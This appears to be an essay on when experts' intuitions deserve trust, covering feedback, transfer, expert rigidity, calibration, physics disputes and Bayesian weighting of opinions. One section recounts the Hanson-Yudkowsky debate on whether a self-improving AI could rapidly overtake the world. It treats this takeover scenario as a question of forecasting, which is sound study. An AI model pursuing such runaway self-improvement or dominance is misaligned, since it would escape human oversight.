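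Whether experience makes an intuition accurate often depends on feedback. A psychotherapist sees within the hour how a patient reacts to a remark, and may get good at choosing remarks. But the same therapist may seldom learn how former patients are doing ten years later, so thirty years of practice can do little to improve long-term predictions. Kahneman thought this was one source of professionals' overconfidence, because success at the first task makes them feel qualified for the second. Klein had mostly studied people who seemed less overconfident. The weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists he knew typically refused to judge matters outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes teach people the limits of their skill. If so, the professionals who get the least of both are the most likely to make judgments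 beyond their competence.

### Feedback that misleads

Feedback can be quick and frequent but still mislead people about whether their intuitions are accurate. Kahneman and Klein give an example that the psychologist Robin Hogarth took from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a doctor often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with his fingers, and he did not wash his hands between patients. He gave typhoid to patients he had singled out, and their illness then seemed to confirm his intuition.

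To him, this looked like an excellent record. He made many predictions, learned the results fairly soon, and kept being right. More practice could only have strengthened his belief in his ability. He could have found the mistake only by making some predictions without touching the patients, or by washing his hands first.

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Hogarth called learning environments "kind" if they lead people to accurate intuitions and "wicked" if they lead people to mistaken ones. Later writers often apply the words to whole fields, so that chess is kind and investing is wicked. *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an article in the business-expertise publication Commoncog, argues that Hogarth meant the conditions under which someone learns. Hogarth's example of a wicked environment is a hospital emergency room. Disease has plenty of valid cues, but emergency doctors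 rarely see how a treatment turns out, because patients go home to their own physicians or move to another ward. If the wards sent the results back, the same doctors would be working in a kinder environment.

A college admissions officer has a milder form of the typhoid doctor's problem. She learns that some of the students she admitted fail, but she never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done at her college. If most applicants can manage the work, most of those she admits will succeed however she chooses them, and she may take their success as a sign that she chooses well.

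### Mathematics and philosophy

Mathematicians and philosophers both train for years and rely on intuition about abstract questions, but mathematicians have a way to find out when their intuitions are wrong. For example, the expression *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who had checked only the first forty values could easily feel that the expression always gives a prime, and this one counterexample proves them wrong. A mathematician who has met several such cases learns to be wary of a pattern even when it has held many times.

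Proofs correct intuition too. Mathematicians count two infinite collections as the same size if their members can be paired with none left over. By that standard, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number can be paired with its double (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6). Most people feel that there are fewer even numbers, since they leave out half of the whole numbers. Students find the result strange at first and later find it obvious. Some conjectures stay open for centuries, so intuitions about them go unchecked, but the people who hold those intuitions have had thousands of others confirmed or refuted.

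Some philosophers claim similar expertise for themselves. Experiments had found that ordinary people's judgments about philosophical cases change with irrelevant details, such as the order in which they read the cases. Defenders of philosophical intuition replied that nobody distrusts mathematicians just because the public has poor intuitions about infinity. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, traces this comparison to the philosopher Kirk Ludwig. Critics answered that philosophical training is unlikely to provide the kind of feedback that makes intuitions accurate.

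Researchers can test whether experience makes philosophers' moral intuitions more reliable without knowing the correct answers to moral questions. If a philosopher's verdict on a case changes with the order of the questions, something other than the case is influencing it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups.

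They then tried to make the effect go away. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects judged versions of the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, someone can push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Across both groups, 24% of those who read the switch case first rated the two acts as morally equal, compared with 45% of those who read the pushing case first. The order swayed philosophers about as much as it swayed the others.

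Wording had a larger effect. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and some participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others read the same choice in terms of deaths: either 600 people would certainly die, or there was a three-in-four chance that all 800 would. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers took the gamble when the options described people saved, and 79% did when they described deaths. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

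Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the effects. They also did not find smaller effects among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, though those groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference. They wrote that the result surprised them.

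Perhaps the philosophers were responding sensibly to the wording. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than if exactly 200 were saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing effects should know the numbers are meant exactly, and so should have shown less of the effect. They also failed to replicate their earlier finding that the order of the cases changes which general moral principles philosophers accept afterwards. There is good evidence that philosophers' verdicts on single cases are unstable, but much less evidence that their principles are.

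A later experiment does not rule out some advantage for philosophers. In the preregistered study reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing influenced both groups, and its effect was somewhat smaller among the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one scenario, about saving swimmers from a shark, only the laypeople changed their answers significantly when the question mentioned a death instead of the rescues. Horvath and Wiegmann concede that this result might not survive a stricter statistical test. They found nothing like the gap between experts and beginners in chess or mathematics.

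Rini objects that such experiments may miss where philosophers' skill lies. Philosophers' first reactions might be no better than anyone else's, but philosophers might use them better, by discarding the ones that seem hasty or unstable before building a theory. She also points out that the trolley problem is new to most laypeople and very familiar to philosophers, so the two groups are not doing the same task. The answers from philosophers with stable opinions count somewhat against her, since those should have been the considered judgments she has in mind. But the experiments did not test her main suggestion, because nobody in them was building a theory. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study that supports it a little, in which philosophers did unusually well on puzzles like the bat and ball. Philosophers seem to be good at catching errors that can be checked, but a judgment about pushing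 the hiker can't be checked in that way.

### Questions to put to an expert

Commoncog quotes a list of questions that Hogarth wrote for people examining their own intuitions. An outsider can ask them of anyone who claims to know something from experience, with small changes and some additions from the research above.

- What do you go by, and has anyone shown that it goes together with the outcome? An expert may be unable to answer the first part, as the nurses were, but somebody who studied the expert's cases should be able to find the cues.
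- How many times have you made this particular judgment? The number of years in the profession is not an answer.
- In how many of those cases did you find out what happened, how soon, and was the result clear enough that you could not have explained it away?
- Could your own actions have brought the result about, or hidden some of the results from you?
- How often were you right, and how often would a beginner, a simple rule or plain luck have been right? Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count superior and repeatable performance as part of expertise.

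Suppose a manager says that after twenty years of interviews she can tell within five minutes who will be good at a job. She has interviewed 500 people but hired only 100, so she doesn't know how the other 400 would have done. For those she hired, she waited about a year for a result, which was usually a performance rating she wrote herself. She also gave the most interesting work to the people who had impressed her at the interview. She may be an excellent judge of applicants, but her experience would look much the same to her if she were not.

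## Does experience carry over to a question unlike those it came from?

A manager who trusts her first five minutes with an applicant may be wrong to do so, but she has at least learned from judging other applicants. Someone who answers an untested question must apply experience from one kind of case to another. Fourteen years after Hogarth introduced kind and wicked environments, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) took up this difficulty in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They separate the learning setting, L, in which a person acquires an intuition, from the target setting, T, in which the person uses it. They call the environment kind if L and T match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

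### Six ways the settings can match or differ

Their example is a personnel manager who chooses applicants by their test scores. In L she has seen the scores of past applicants and how well those she hired did their jobs. In T she has a new applicant's score and must predict how that person will do.

| How L relates to T | What has happened at the firm | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Scores predict performance perfectly | Nothing |
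| They match apart from chance | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Single predictions miss, in no consistent direction |
| L leaves out part of T | She hired only people who scored above 10 | She has never seen how a low scorer performs |
| T is only a part of L | The local university lowered its standards, and the best candidates stopped applying | She still expects a few stars in each year's intake |
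| They overlap, but each has something the other lacks | The people she hired got special treatment, such as excellent mentors | She credits the test with what the mentors did |
| They have nothing in common | She judges by looks, which have no bearing on the job | Her predictions are no better than guesses |

Only the first two rows describe kind environments. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a kind environment can still be hard to predict. A manager who has seen every sort of applicant but uses a very noisy test may predict worse than one who has an excellent test but has only seen high scorers. However, more hiring will gradually reduce the effects of chance, but not the effects of having seen only high scorers.

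More hiring does much less for a systematic mismatch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm rates its staff out of 100. New hires would average 60 on their own, but mentors raise this to 70, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15. The firm then ends the mentoring. If the manager predicts the average of future hires from *n* past ones, her typical error is

typical error = √(*b*² + σ²/*n*),

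where *b* is the systematic difference between L and T, here 10 points, and σ is the standard deviation. After 4 hires the typical error is 12.5 points, after 25 it is 10.4, and after 900 it is 10.01. It can never fall below 10. Meanwhile the average she has observed settles ever more firmly around 70, so she has good reason, as far as she can tell, to feel surer of it. A single year's results without mentors would teach her more than the previous 900 hires.

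An untested question has no outcome yet to show whether experience carries over to it. A harbour pilot about to enter an uncharted channel, for example, may have learned to judge depth from the colour of the water. If the bottom is sand, as it was in the channels she knows, her judgement will be reliable. If it is dark rock, the same colour means a different depth, and two hundred earlier passages over sand will have made her confident in the wrong reading. She can compare the new channel's conditions with those of the old ones, but she can't compare results until she has made the passage.

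Disasters widen the gaps in L by removing people who could have reported what went wrong. Hogarth and colleagues describe this survivorship bias in business, where failed entrepreneurs disappear from view and the rest make a new venture look safer than it is. A mountain guide with thirty years of safe crossings on a slope has learned something, but guides who died after misjudging the same slope cannot report what happened.

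People nevertheless tend to assume that T is like L. Hogarth and colleagues suggest several reasons. A rough idea of the direction is often enough, and the assumption provides one with little effort. Doubting it requires people to think about how they learned what they know, which many find difficult. Even when people know that something is missing from L, they may have no good way to correct for it. The manager who knows that she has never hired a low scorer could assume that low scorers would do badly, or only slightly worse than the lowest scorers she has hired, but her records don't show which assumption is right.

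One remedy is to build a learning setting that does match. In a 2011 experiment, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the outcomes of chance processes one after another instead of reading a description. Their participants then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Flight simulators help pilots in much the same way. But whoever builds a simulator must already know how the real system behaves, so nobody can build a reliable one for an untested question.

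### What research on transfer has found

Psychologists call it transfer when a skill learned in one setting carries over to another, and they have argued about it for a century. Transfer is near when the settings are similar, as when a garage mechanic repairs a new model with a familiar design, and far when they are very different, as when a chess player tries to apply the game's strategic principles to politics. In 1903 Edward Thorndike proposed that a skill carries over to the extent that the two settings share identical elements, so someone who has learned tennis should find other racquet sports easier to learn.

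Researchers still disagree about how often far transfer happens. Detterman (1993) argued that people rarely transfer what they learn, though he conceded that the history of civilisation looks like a long series of old principles put to new uses. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that some researchers think evidence of transfer is very hard to find, while others think transfer is everywhere if one knows where to look.

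Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, thought that the two camps were comparing different things. They sorted studies along nine dimensions. Suppose a student learns in a psychology class to ask, of any treatment, how people did without it. Six of the dimensions concern the context in which she later uses this lesson:

- the subject, which might be psychology again or farming
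- the place
- the time that has passed
- the purpose, such as passing an exam or earning a living
- whether she is alone or with others
- the medium, such as writing or talking

The other three concern what she carries over: the kind of skill (a fixed procedure or a general principle), the kind of improvement (speed, accuracy or a better approach), and whether she must remember the lesson unprompted. The student may use the lesson perfectly in an exam the next morning but fail to think of it ten years later when a salesman praises a fertiliser.

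Barnett and Ceci concluded that no single figure can sensibly describe how well far transfer works. The evidence for it is substantial under some conditions, but for many of the most important questions, researchers have not tested the conditions that matter. Calling a new question "far" from an expert's experience therefore means little without specifying how it differs. Chess masters lost most of their advantage in remembering positions when the boards were random, even though only the arrangement of the pieces was unfamiliar.

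These experiments also have a limit that matters more for untested questions than for education. To score performance on a new task, researchers must know the right answers. The experiments can therefore show that people sometimes handle unfamiliar problems well, but only problems that somebody else has already solved. Likewise, when old habits interfere with a new task, learners usually correct themselves after some practice. A person who drives abroad on the other side of the road, for example, makes most of their mistakes in the first few days. People answering an untested question have no such period of practice in which to correct their mistakes.

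### Whether expertise makes people rigid

Experience might even be a handicap if people who know a field well find it hard to see it differently. Dane, in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, calls this cognitive entrenchment, meaning that a person's ways of organising knowledge about a field have become very stable.

Some experiments seem to support this. Frensch and Sternberg had experts and novices play altered versions of bridge against a computer. Changes to the game's deep structure disrupted the experts' play more than the novices', while changes to its appearance disrupted the novices' play more. Hecht and Proffitt found that waitresses and bartenders were worse at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container than people with less experience serving drinks. Wiley gave people word puzzles in which knowledge of baseball suggested wrong answers,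 and those who knew more about baseball did worse.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, doubt that these results show much about experts. A bartender is an expert at carrying drinks, which is a different skill from estimating angles, and a bridge player is not an expert at a newly invented game. The bridge experts also still beat the novices at the altered game, though by a smaller margin.

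Bilalić and his colleagues instead tested chess players at chess, using positions that had a familiar but slower solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution stopped even experts from finding the better one, and cut their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. Stronger players were less affected. An earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma indicates that the better solution was not simply too hard to find. When a familiar solution was available, only 11% of the solutions his players chose were the best ones. When he moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, a matched group found the best one 69% of the time. Each group had only six players, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is large.

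A method that worked blocked these players. Abraham Luchins had shown the same thing in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After five puzzles that all needed the same long method, over 80% of participants kept using it on puzzles that had a much shorter solution. When he gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people in a later control group who had not done the first five. Failure gives people a reason to look for another method, but on an untested question the old method can keep giving answers that nobody can yet show to be wrong.

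Dane thinks experts can avoid entrenchment, and that its extent depends on their surroundings and what they pay attention to, as well as on how expert they are. His work and that of Bilalić's team give an onlooker little reason to prefer beginners. Whether the novelty is deep or superficial seems to matter, though, since experts in the bridge study lost more of their advantage when the structure of the game changed than when its appearance did.

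### Noticing that a case is new

Klein thought that good experts often know when their experience doesn't apply. In their joint paper, Kahneman and Klein describe physicians who sense that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Klein regarded this ability to recognise an anomaly as a mark of authentic expertise. If he is right, an expert who lacks the skill to judge a new case may at least be able to say so.

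Their own example of firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding is a hard test of this idea. A commander judges a building by what he can see, hear and feel, so he can notice an anomaly only if it changes something he knows how to observe. If the shielding is missing from steel deep inside the walls, the fire may look much like others he has fought until the steel gives way.

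The description fits the World Trade Center in September 2001, where the aircraft knocked fireproofing off the steel. As Klein would expect, the commanders there recognised the anomaly and changed their plan because of it, soon deciding that they could not put the fires out and could only rescue people. Yet according to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, none of the chiefs present believed that either tower could collapse completely, though one senior chief worried that the upper floors might begin to fall within a few hours. They did not know from experience what the anomaly would lead to, because no tower of that kind had ever come down in a fire.

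An expert who says that a case is unlike anything she has met is probably right, and her predictions about it deserve less trust. Her judgment that a case is familiar is weaker evidence, because the case may differ in a way she has never needed to check.

### Calibrating an intuition

The philosopher Robert Cummins turned a similar worry into a general argument against relying on intuitions. In his 1998 essay *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium*, he compared intuition to a scientific instrument. Before scientists trust a new instrument, they calibrate it by checking its readings against answers obtained another way. Someone who doubts a telescope can point it at a distant tower, note what it shows, and then walk over to check.

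Cummins asked what independent check, like the walk, philosophers could have on their intuitions about, say, what counts as knowledge. He thought the intuitions were useless as evidence either way, because philosophers who had another way to reach the answer would not need them, and philosophers who had no other way could not check them and so had no right to rely on them.

The argument also applies to untested questions, though in a milder form. Such a question may be answered one day, and people could then see whose intuition was right. But they want to use the intuition now, before anyone can check it.

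Taken strictly, however, the demand rules out too much, because people eventually use every useful instrument on cases where they haven't checked it. When Galileo turned his telescope on the moon, nobody could go there to check what he saw. He could calibrate it only on things on Earth, and some of his critics suspected that it might not work the same way on the heavens. In Hogarth's terms, calibration always takes place in L, so relying on a reading in T requires that T resemble L in the ways that affect the reading. There was good reason to think this was true for the telescope, because light from a tower and light from the moon pass through the same lenses in the same way.

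Defenders of intuition have a broader reply, which the philosopher Ernest Sosa made around the time Cummins's essay appeared. Perception cannot be checked independently either. People check their eyesight by looking again, touching, or asking others what they see, and all of these rely on perception. If a source of belief were worthless until someone had checked it by independent means, nobody could trust their eyes or memory, or calibrate a telescope.

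This reply shows that a source may deserve some trust before anyone has calibrated it, but it helps much less with a particular intuition about an untested question. Perception comes with checks. Sight and touch can disagree but usually don't, a person who misjudges a step falls, and people who look at the same tower mostly agree about its height. These checks are missing when two people have strong, opposite intuitions about something nobody has seen. At least one of the intuitions must be wrong, and the general trust Sosa places in intuition applies equally to both.

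Part of what Cummins wanted is still possible. If a person's intuitions about similar questions have turned out right, that is some evidence that their intuition about the next question is right too. The evidence is stronger the more similar the questions are.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on testing ideas nearby

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated at length whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a single system might overtake the rest of the world. Neither could point to a case of this, so they spent much of the debate on which earlier events were similar enough to be relevant. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts.

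Hanson compared self-improving AI to the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, even though its approach sounds like one that would lead to runaway improvement. Hanson asked why a small group of AI minds should do so much better. Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI flabbergasting. He thought the nearest event in importance was the beginning of life.

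Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which abstraction to use. An abstraction groups things by certain features and ignores the rest, and a good one for one purpose can be useless for another. Hanson observed that a hammer's texture and colour are irrelevant to someone who wants to know how hard it is to carry, but matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall as art. He grouped a self-improving AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, as events that sped up growth. He wanted to use the ideas for studying growth that economists had spent decades testing. Yudkowsky preferred an approach he had largely worked out himself, which grouped AI by what he called optimization, the power to find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones.

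In a post called "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson argued that people should first try out new theories where they know a lot, because new theories are very easy to invent. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. For example, a physicist who explains the huge voids between galaxies by a new kind of matter should ask where on Earth one might find or make some. When people must judge something far from their experience, they should use ideas that have worked well close by.

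Yudkowsky replied by asking how Hanson would have wanted someone to predict the arrival of human intelligence if they could use only abstractions testable beforehand. Hanson answered that it was very hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and that some possible observers might not have had enough to do a decent job.

That was a real but limited concession. An observer with only old abstractions could miss something new and enormous, but wouldn't necessarily have done better with an untested abstraction, since there are many of those and most are wrong.

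Yudkowsky still wanted to rely on nearby tests. He distinguished two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that Socrates is human and that humans who drink hemlock die. The other is to work out from his body chemistry that a poison in the hemlock will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles. Someone who knows how such molecules behave can do this without ever having seen it happen. New things can consist of familiar parts in a new arrangement. He thought nobody could have predicted life by comparing it with earlier events of its kind, because there were none, but the atoms in the first living things behaved like any other atoms.

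So both men relied on experience, but at different levels. Hanson looked for whole events that resembled the one in question, while Yudkowsky looked for familiar parts and processes from which he could work out how a new whole would behave. Yudkowsky's method can be applied to events with no precedent, but the reasoning from parts to whole has to be correct, and it gets longer and less certain as the number of parts grows. That reasoning is fairly safe for atoms and a known poison, but much less safe for minds, economies and research programmes.

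Yudkowsky's further argument, which is harder to answer, was that past data often fit several abstractions equally well. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially. One could describe this as growth over time, growth with the money companies invest, or growth with the amount of thinking researchers do. As long as the researchers are humans, who think at a steady speed, the record does not clearly favour any one description. If the researchers ran on the latest chips, the descriptions would give very different predictions. An abstraction can therefore fit every nearby case and still fail in T.

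Hanson answered that he had no strict rule against untested ideas, but that people should have less confidence in an abstraction the less others have tested it and the further they take it from the cases where it was tested. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that they neglect such tests. He suggests tests such as checking whether an abstract claim holds in specific examples, or whether two related abstractions give the same answer about the same thing.

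The same dispute came up again between the web developer Maciej Cegłowski and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). Cegłowski had given a talk that cast doubt on fears about superhuman AI, partly because so many people in history have wrongly expected the world to be transformed in their lifetime. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* objects that anyone who reasons this way will miss every "first". Plenty of people had wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers on that basis lost. The response adds that missing every first does little harm when experiments are cheap, but is a fatal flaw when they are not.

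This is a fair point about consequences, and it is a reason to examine claims of a "first", but it does not make them likely to be true. A person who believed everyone who claimed to have built a flying machine would have been wrong nearly every time. MIRI advises looking at the engineering instead of the history of cranks. That was sound advice for aeroplanes, because the Wrights had wind-tunnel measurements. It helps less when people still disagree after they have run out of arguments, as Goertzel and Muehlhauser did.

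### Rutherford, Szilard and cold fusion

Two disputes in physics show experience failing and succeeding on questions that were new at the time.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking moonshine. Nobody alive had more experience studying nuclei. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, had done little nuclear research. He later said that a newspaper report of the speech annoyed him and made him think about how Rutherford might be wrong.

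Rutherford had good grounds. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the energy of one proton, but nearly all the protons missed. If each proton carries half a million electronvolts and one in a hundred million splits a nucleus, which is roughly what they found, each split takes 50 trillion electronvolts, about three million times what it releases.

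Szilard thought that one split might cause others. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, also in Rutherford's laboratory. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it as it repels a proton. If a nucleus of some element released two neutrons whenever one neutron split it, each split could cause two more. After 80 doublings, the last round alone would have 2⁸⁰ splits, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's calculation about wasted protons would no longer apply.

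Szilard did not know which element would do this, and some of his early candidates were wrong. By late 1938 he had nearly given up. Then Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium, and four years later a Chicago team that included Szilard ran the first controlled chain reaction.

The other dispute began in March 1989, when Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The cell seemed to give off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Both were experienced electrochemists, and Fleischmann was a distinguished one.

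Many nuclear physicists did not believe Fleischmann and Pons's claim of cold fusion. From decades of studying deuterium fusion, they knew that about half of the reactions release a neutron. One watt of fusion power should therefore produce about a trillion neutrons per second, enough to endanger anyone in the room. But Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, and they reported many millions of times fewer neutrons than their claim required. Within months, several well-equipped laboratories had tried the experiment without finding fusion. Thirty years later, Berlinguette and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) that a Google-funded programme of experiments had also found no evidence of it.

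In both disputes the most experienced nuclear physicists said that a supposed source of energy would not work. Rutherford's L consisted of splits that each needed a particle from outside. His T, as he stated it, was every way of getting power from atoms, including ways nobody had thought of. L left out the part of T that mattered. His experience supported the narrower, correct claim that nobody would get useful power by firing protons at lithium.

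The physicists in 1989 needed much less from their experience. They knew the particles in the jar and had measured how those particles fuse. The palladium around them was new, but the forces in a metal involve a few electronvolts per atom, compared with millions in a nucleus. So the physicists had a reason to think that the difference between L and T would not affect the result. Their doubts also led to a prediction that anyone with a neutron detector could check within weeks. The chemists had plenty of relevant experience too, but it was in measuring heat, and they drew a conclusion about nuclei.

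Even so, an onlooker in 1989 could not have been certain. Supporters of Fleischmann and Pons argued that fusion inside a metal might follow an unknown path that produces few neutrons, and Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, took the possibility seriously. The physicists were in much the same position as Rutherford when judging an unknown mechanism, and the failed replications did more than their experience to settle that part of the dispute.

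Such stories are poor evidence of how often experienced people are wrong. People retell Rutherford's remark because it turned out badly. When an expert dismisses an idea that comes to nothing, there is usually no story. Suppose experts reject 1,000 bold ideas, of which 10 would have worked, and later writers retell 8 of those 10 rejections but only 12 of the other 990. A reader of all 20 stories would find the experts wrong in 40% of them, although they were wrong in only 1% of their rejections. The reader's L leaves out most of T, just as the manager's does when she hires only high scorers. To estimate the true rate, someone would have to collect the experts' rejections as they made them, before anyone knew which would become famous.

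## How can an onlooker weigh the two intuitions?

An onlooker who has heard all the arguments and is still undecided can deliberately weight the two positions by how reliable each side seems, which Wei Dai thought onlookers already do. In *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, he suggested judging reliability by how an intuition probably arose, how many people hold it, and how accurate each person's earlier intuitions were. He also wanted the parties to supply this information along with their arguments.

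Commenters tried to weigh Goertzel's intuitions by his track record. Wei Dai pointed to an article in which Goertzel described running an AGI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom. Goertzel believed he had been close to success when the boom ended, but by 2012 that looked very unlikely. This counts against his intuitions about how near AGI is. It is weaker evidence about his intuition that a well-raised AGI would be benevolent, since people can be good at one part of their work and bad at another. The Singularity Institute had no such failure, but it had no successes on the question either. The commenters never settled how much any of this should count.

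### Intuitions as signals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the proposal exact. It is simplest with odds. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is that a certain person has a certain intuition. The onlooker asks how often the person has such intuitions when the claims are true and how often when they are false, much as one might test a smoke alarm by how often it sounds with and without a fire.

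Suppose a specialist and a newcomer disagree about whether a danger is real, and the onlooker starts with odds of 1 to 1. The specialist says "no" in 20% of cases where a danger is real and in 80% of cases where it is not, so her "no" has a ratio of 20/80, or 1/4. The newcomer says "yes" in 60% of cases where a danger is real and in 40% where it is not, a ratio of 1.5. If they reached their answers independently, the new odds are

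1 × 1/4 × 1.5 = 0.375,

which is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or 27%. The specialist has pulled the onlooker well below 50%, as one would expect.

But those figures for the specialist may come from cases unlike the one in dispute. The table shows what happens if her judgment is less reliable in the new setting while everything else stays the same.

| How often she says "no" if the danger is real | How often she says "no" if it is not | Her ratio | Probability of danger |
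|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 27% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.43 | 39% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 45% | 55% | 0.82 | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 60% |

At 45% and 55%, the onlooker thinks the danger is more likely than not, so the newcomer's fairly weak intuition has outweighed the specialist's. The calculation does not include years of experience. The specialist may have worked for thirty years and been right 95% of the time in her usual cases, but if her figures for this question are 45% and 55%, the answer is still 55%. Longer experience helps only if it makes her more reliable in the new setting, which depends on how that setting differs from the old one.

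A good record can also have a ratio close to 1. The experts in the earlier example rejected 1,000 bold ideas and were wrong about only 10. If they reject every bold idea, their rejection has a ratio of exactly 1, and an onlooker learns nothing from it beyond the fact that most bold ideas fail. But if they also accepted 30 good ideas and 10 bad ones, they rejected 10 of 40 good ideas and 990 of 1,000 bad ones, so a rejection has a ratio of about 1/4. The onlooker needs to know what the experts accepted to tell these two cases apart.

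By the same reasoning, an onlooker should ignore an intuition whose source has nothing to do with the truth. Such a source would produce the intuition equally often whether the claim is true or false, so its ratio is 1. A commenter in the 2012 thread suggested treating an intuition with a flawed source as evidence against the claim, but that would be correct only if the source were wrong more often than chance.

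Nobody can measure these percentages for an untested question, so an onlooker has to estimate them. If she thinks it equally likely that the specialist's experience carries over fully and that it barely carries over, she can average the two sets of figures. The specialist then says "no" in 32.5% of cases with a danger and 67.5% of cases without one, and the probability of danger is 42%. She also has to estimate the starting odds, so two onlookers who agree about the specialist and the newcomer can still disagree about the danger. An onlooker who began at 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1 would put the probability of danger at 4% if the specialist's experience carried over fully and 12% if it barely did.

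### Ten people who agree

Wei Dai's list included the number of people who hold an intuition, and this number seems to matter a great deal when ratios are multiplied. If ten newcomers say "yes" and each has a ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Combined with the specialist's 1/4, that gives a 94% probability of danger.

This is correct only if the ten reached their answers independently. If they learned about the danger from one another, or all from the same book, they are closer to the three neighbours who had heard about the watered milk from the same person. Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent opinions *n* similar ones are worth:

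effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Here *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone makes the same errors. If each estimate has variance σ², the average of *n* estimates has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula for the effective number.

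In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), the mathematician Roger Cooke provides a value of *r* to try. He studied 40 panels of experts who had estimated quantities in their own fields, such as the volume of a volcanic eruption, and whose estimates he could compare with the true values. The average correlation between experts on the same panel was 0.39, which is unsurprising because they often had similar training and read the same literature. With *r* at 0.39, ten opinions count as about 2.2 independent ones, and a thousand count as less than 2.6. The ten newcomers' combined ratio falls from 58 to about 2.5, and the probability of danger falls from 94% to 38%.

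Raising a ratio to the power of 2.2 is only an approximation, and Cooke's experts were estimating measurable technical quantities. People who share an intuition about something nobody has seen may have even less independent information. The discount also applies to specialists, since ten who trained in the same laboratory may all have missed the same thing. Newcomers from different backgrounds could be less alike in what they miss.

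Cooke also found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well the panel would do. Experts who agreed more with their colleagues tended to be more accurate on panels that were accurate overall, but less accurate on panels that were not. Agreement is therefore little help to an onlooker who does not already know whether the panel is accurate.

In *On Disagreement, Again*, Hanson recommends something like an average of everyone's opinions, weighted by knowledge, intelligence, stubbornness and so on. Someone with as much expertise as the others may depart from the apparent consensus, but only on specific evidence that the topic badly distorts most people's thinking. In his example, his wife wakes at night and tells him he is snoring, and he, half asleep, denies it because he doesn't remember hearing himself. He would deny it whether or not he was snoring, so his denial has a likelihood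 ratio of about 1, and the same denial from a thousand sleepers would add no evidence.

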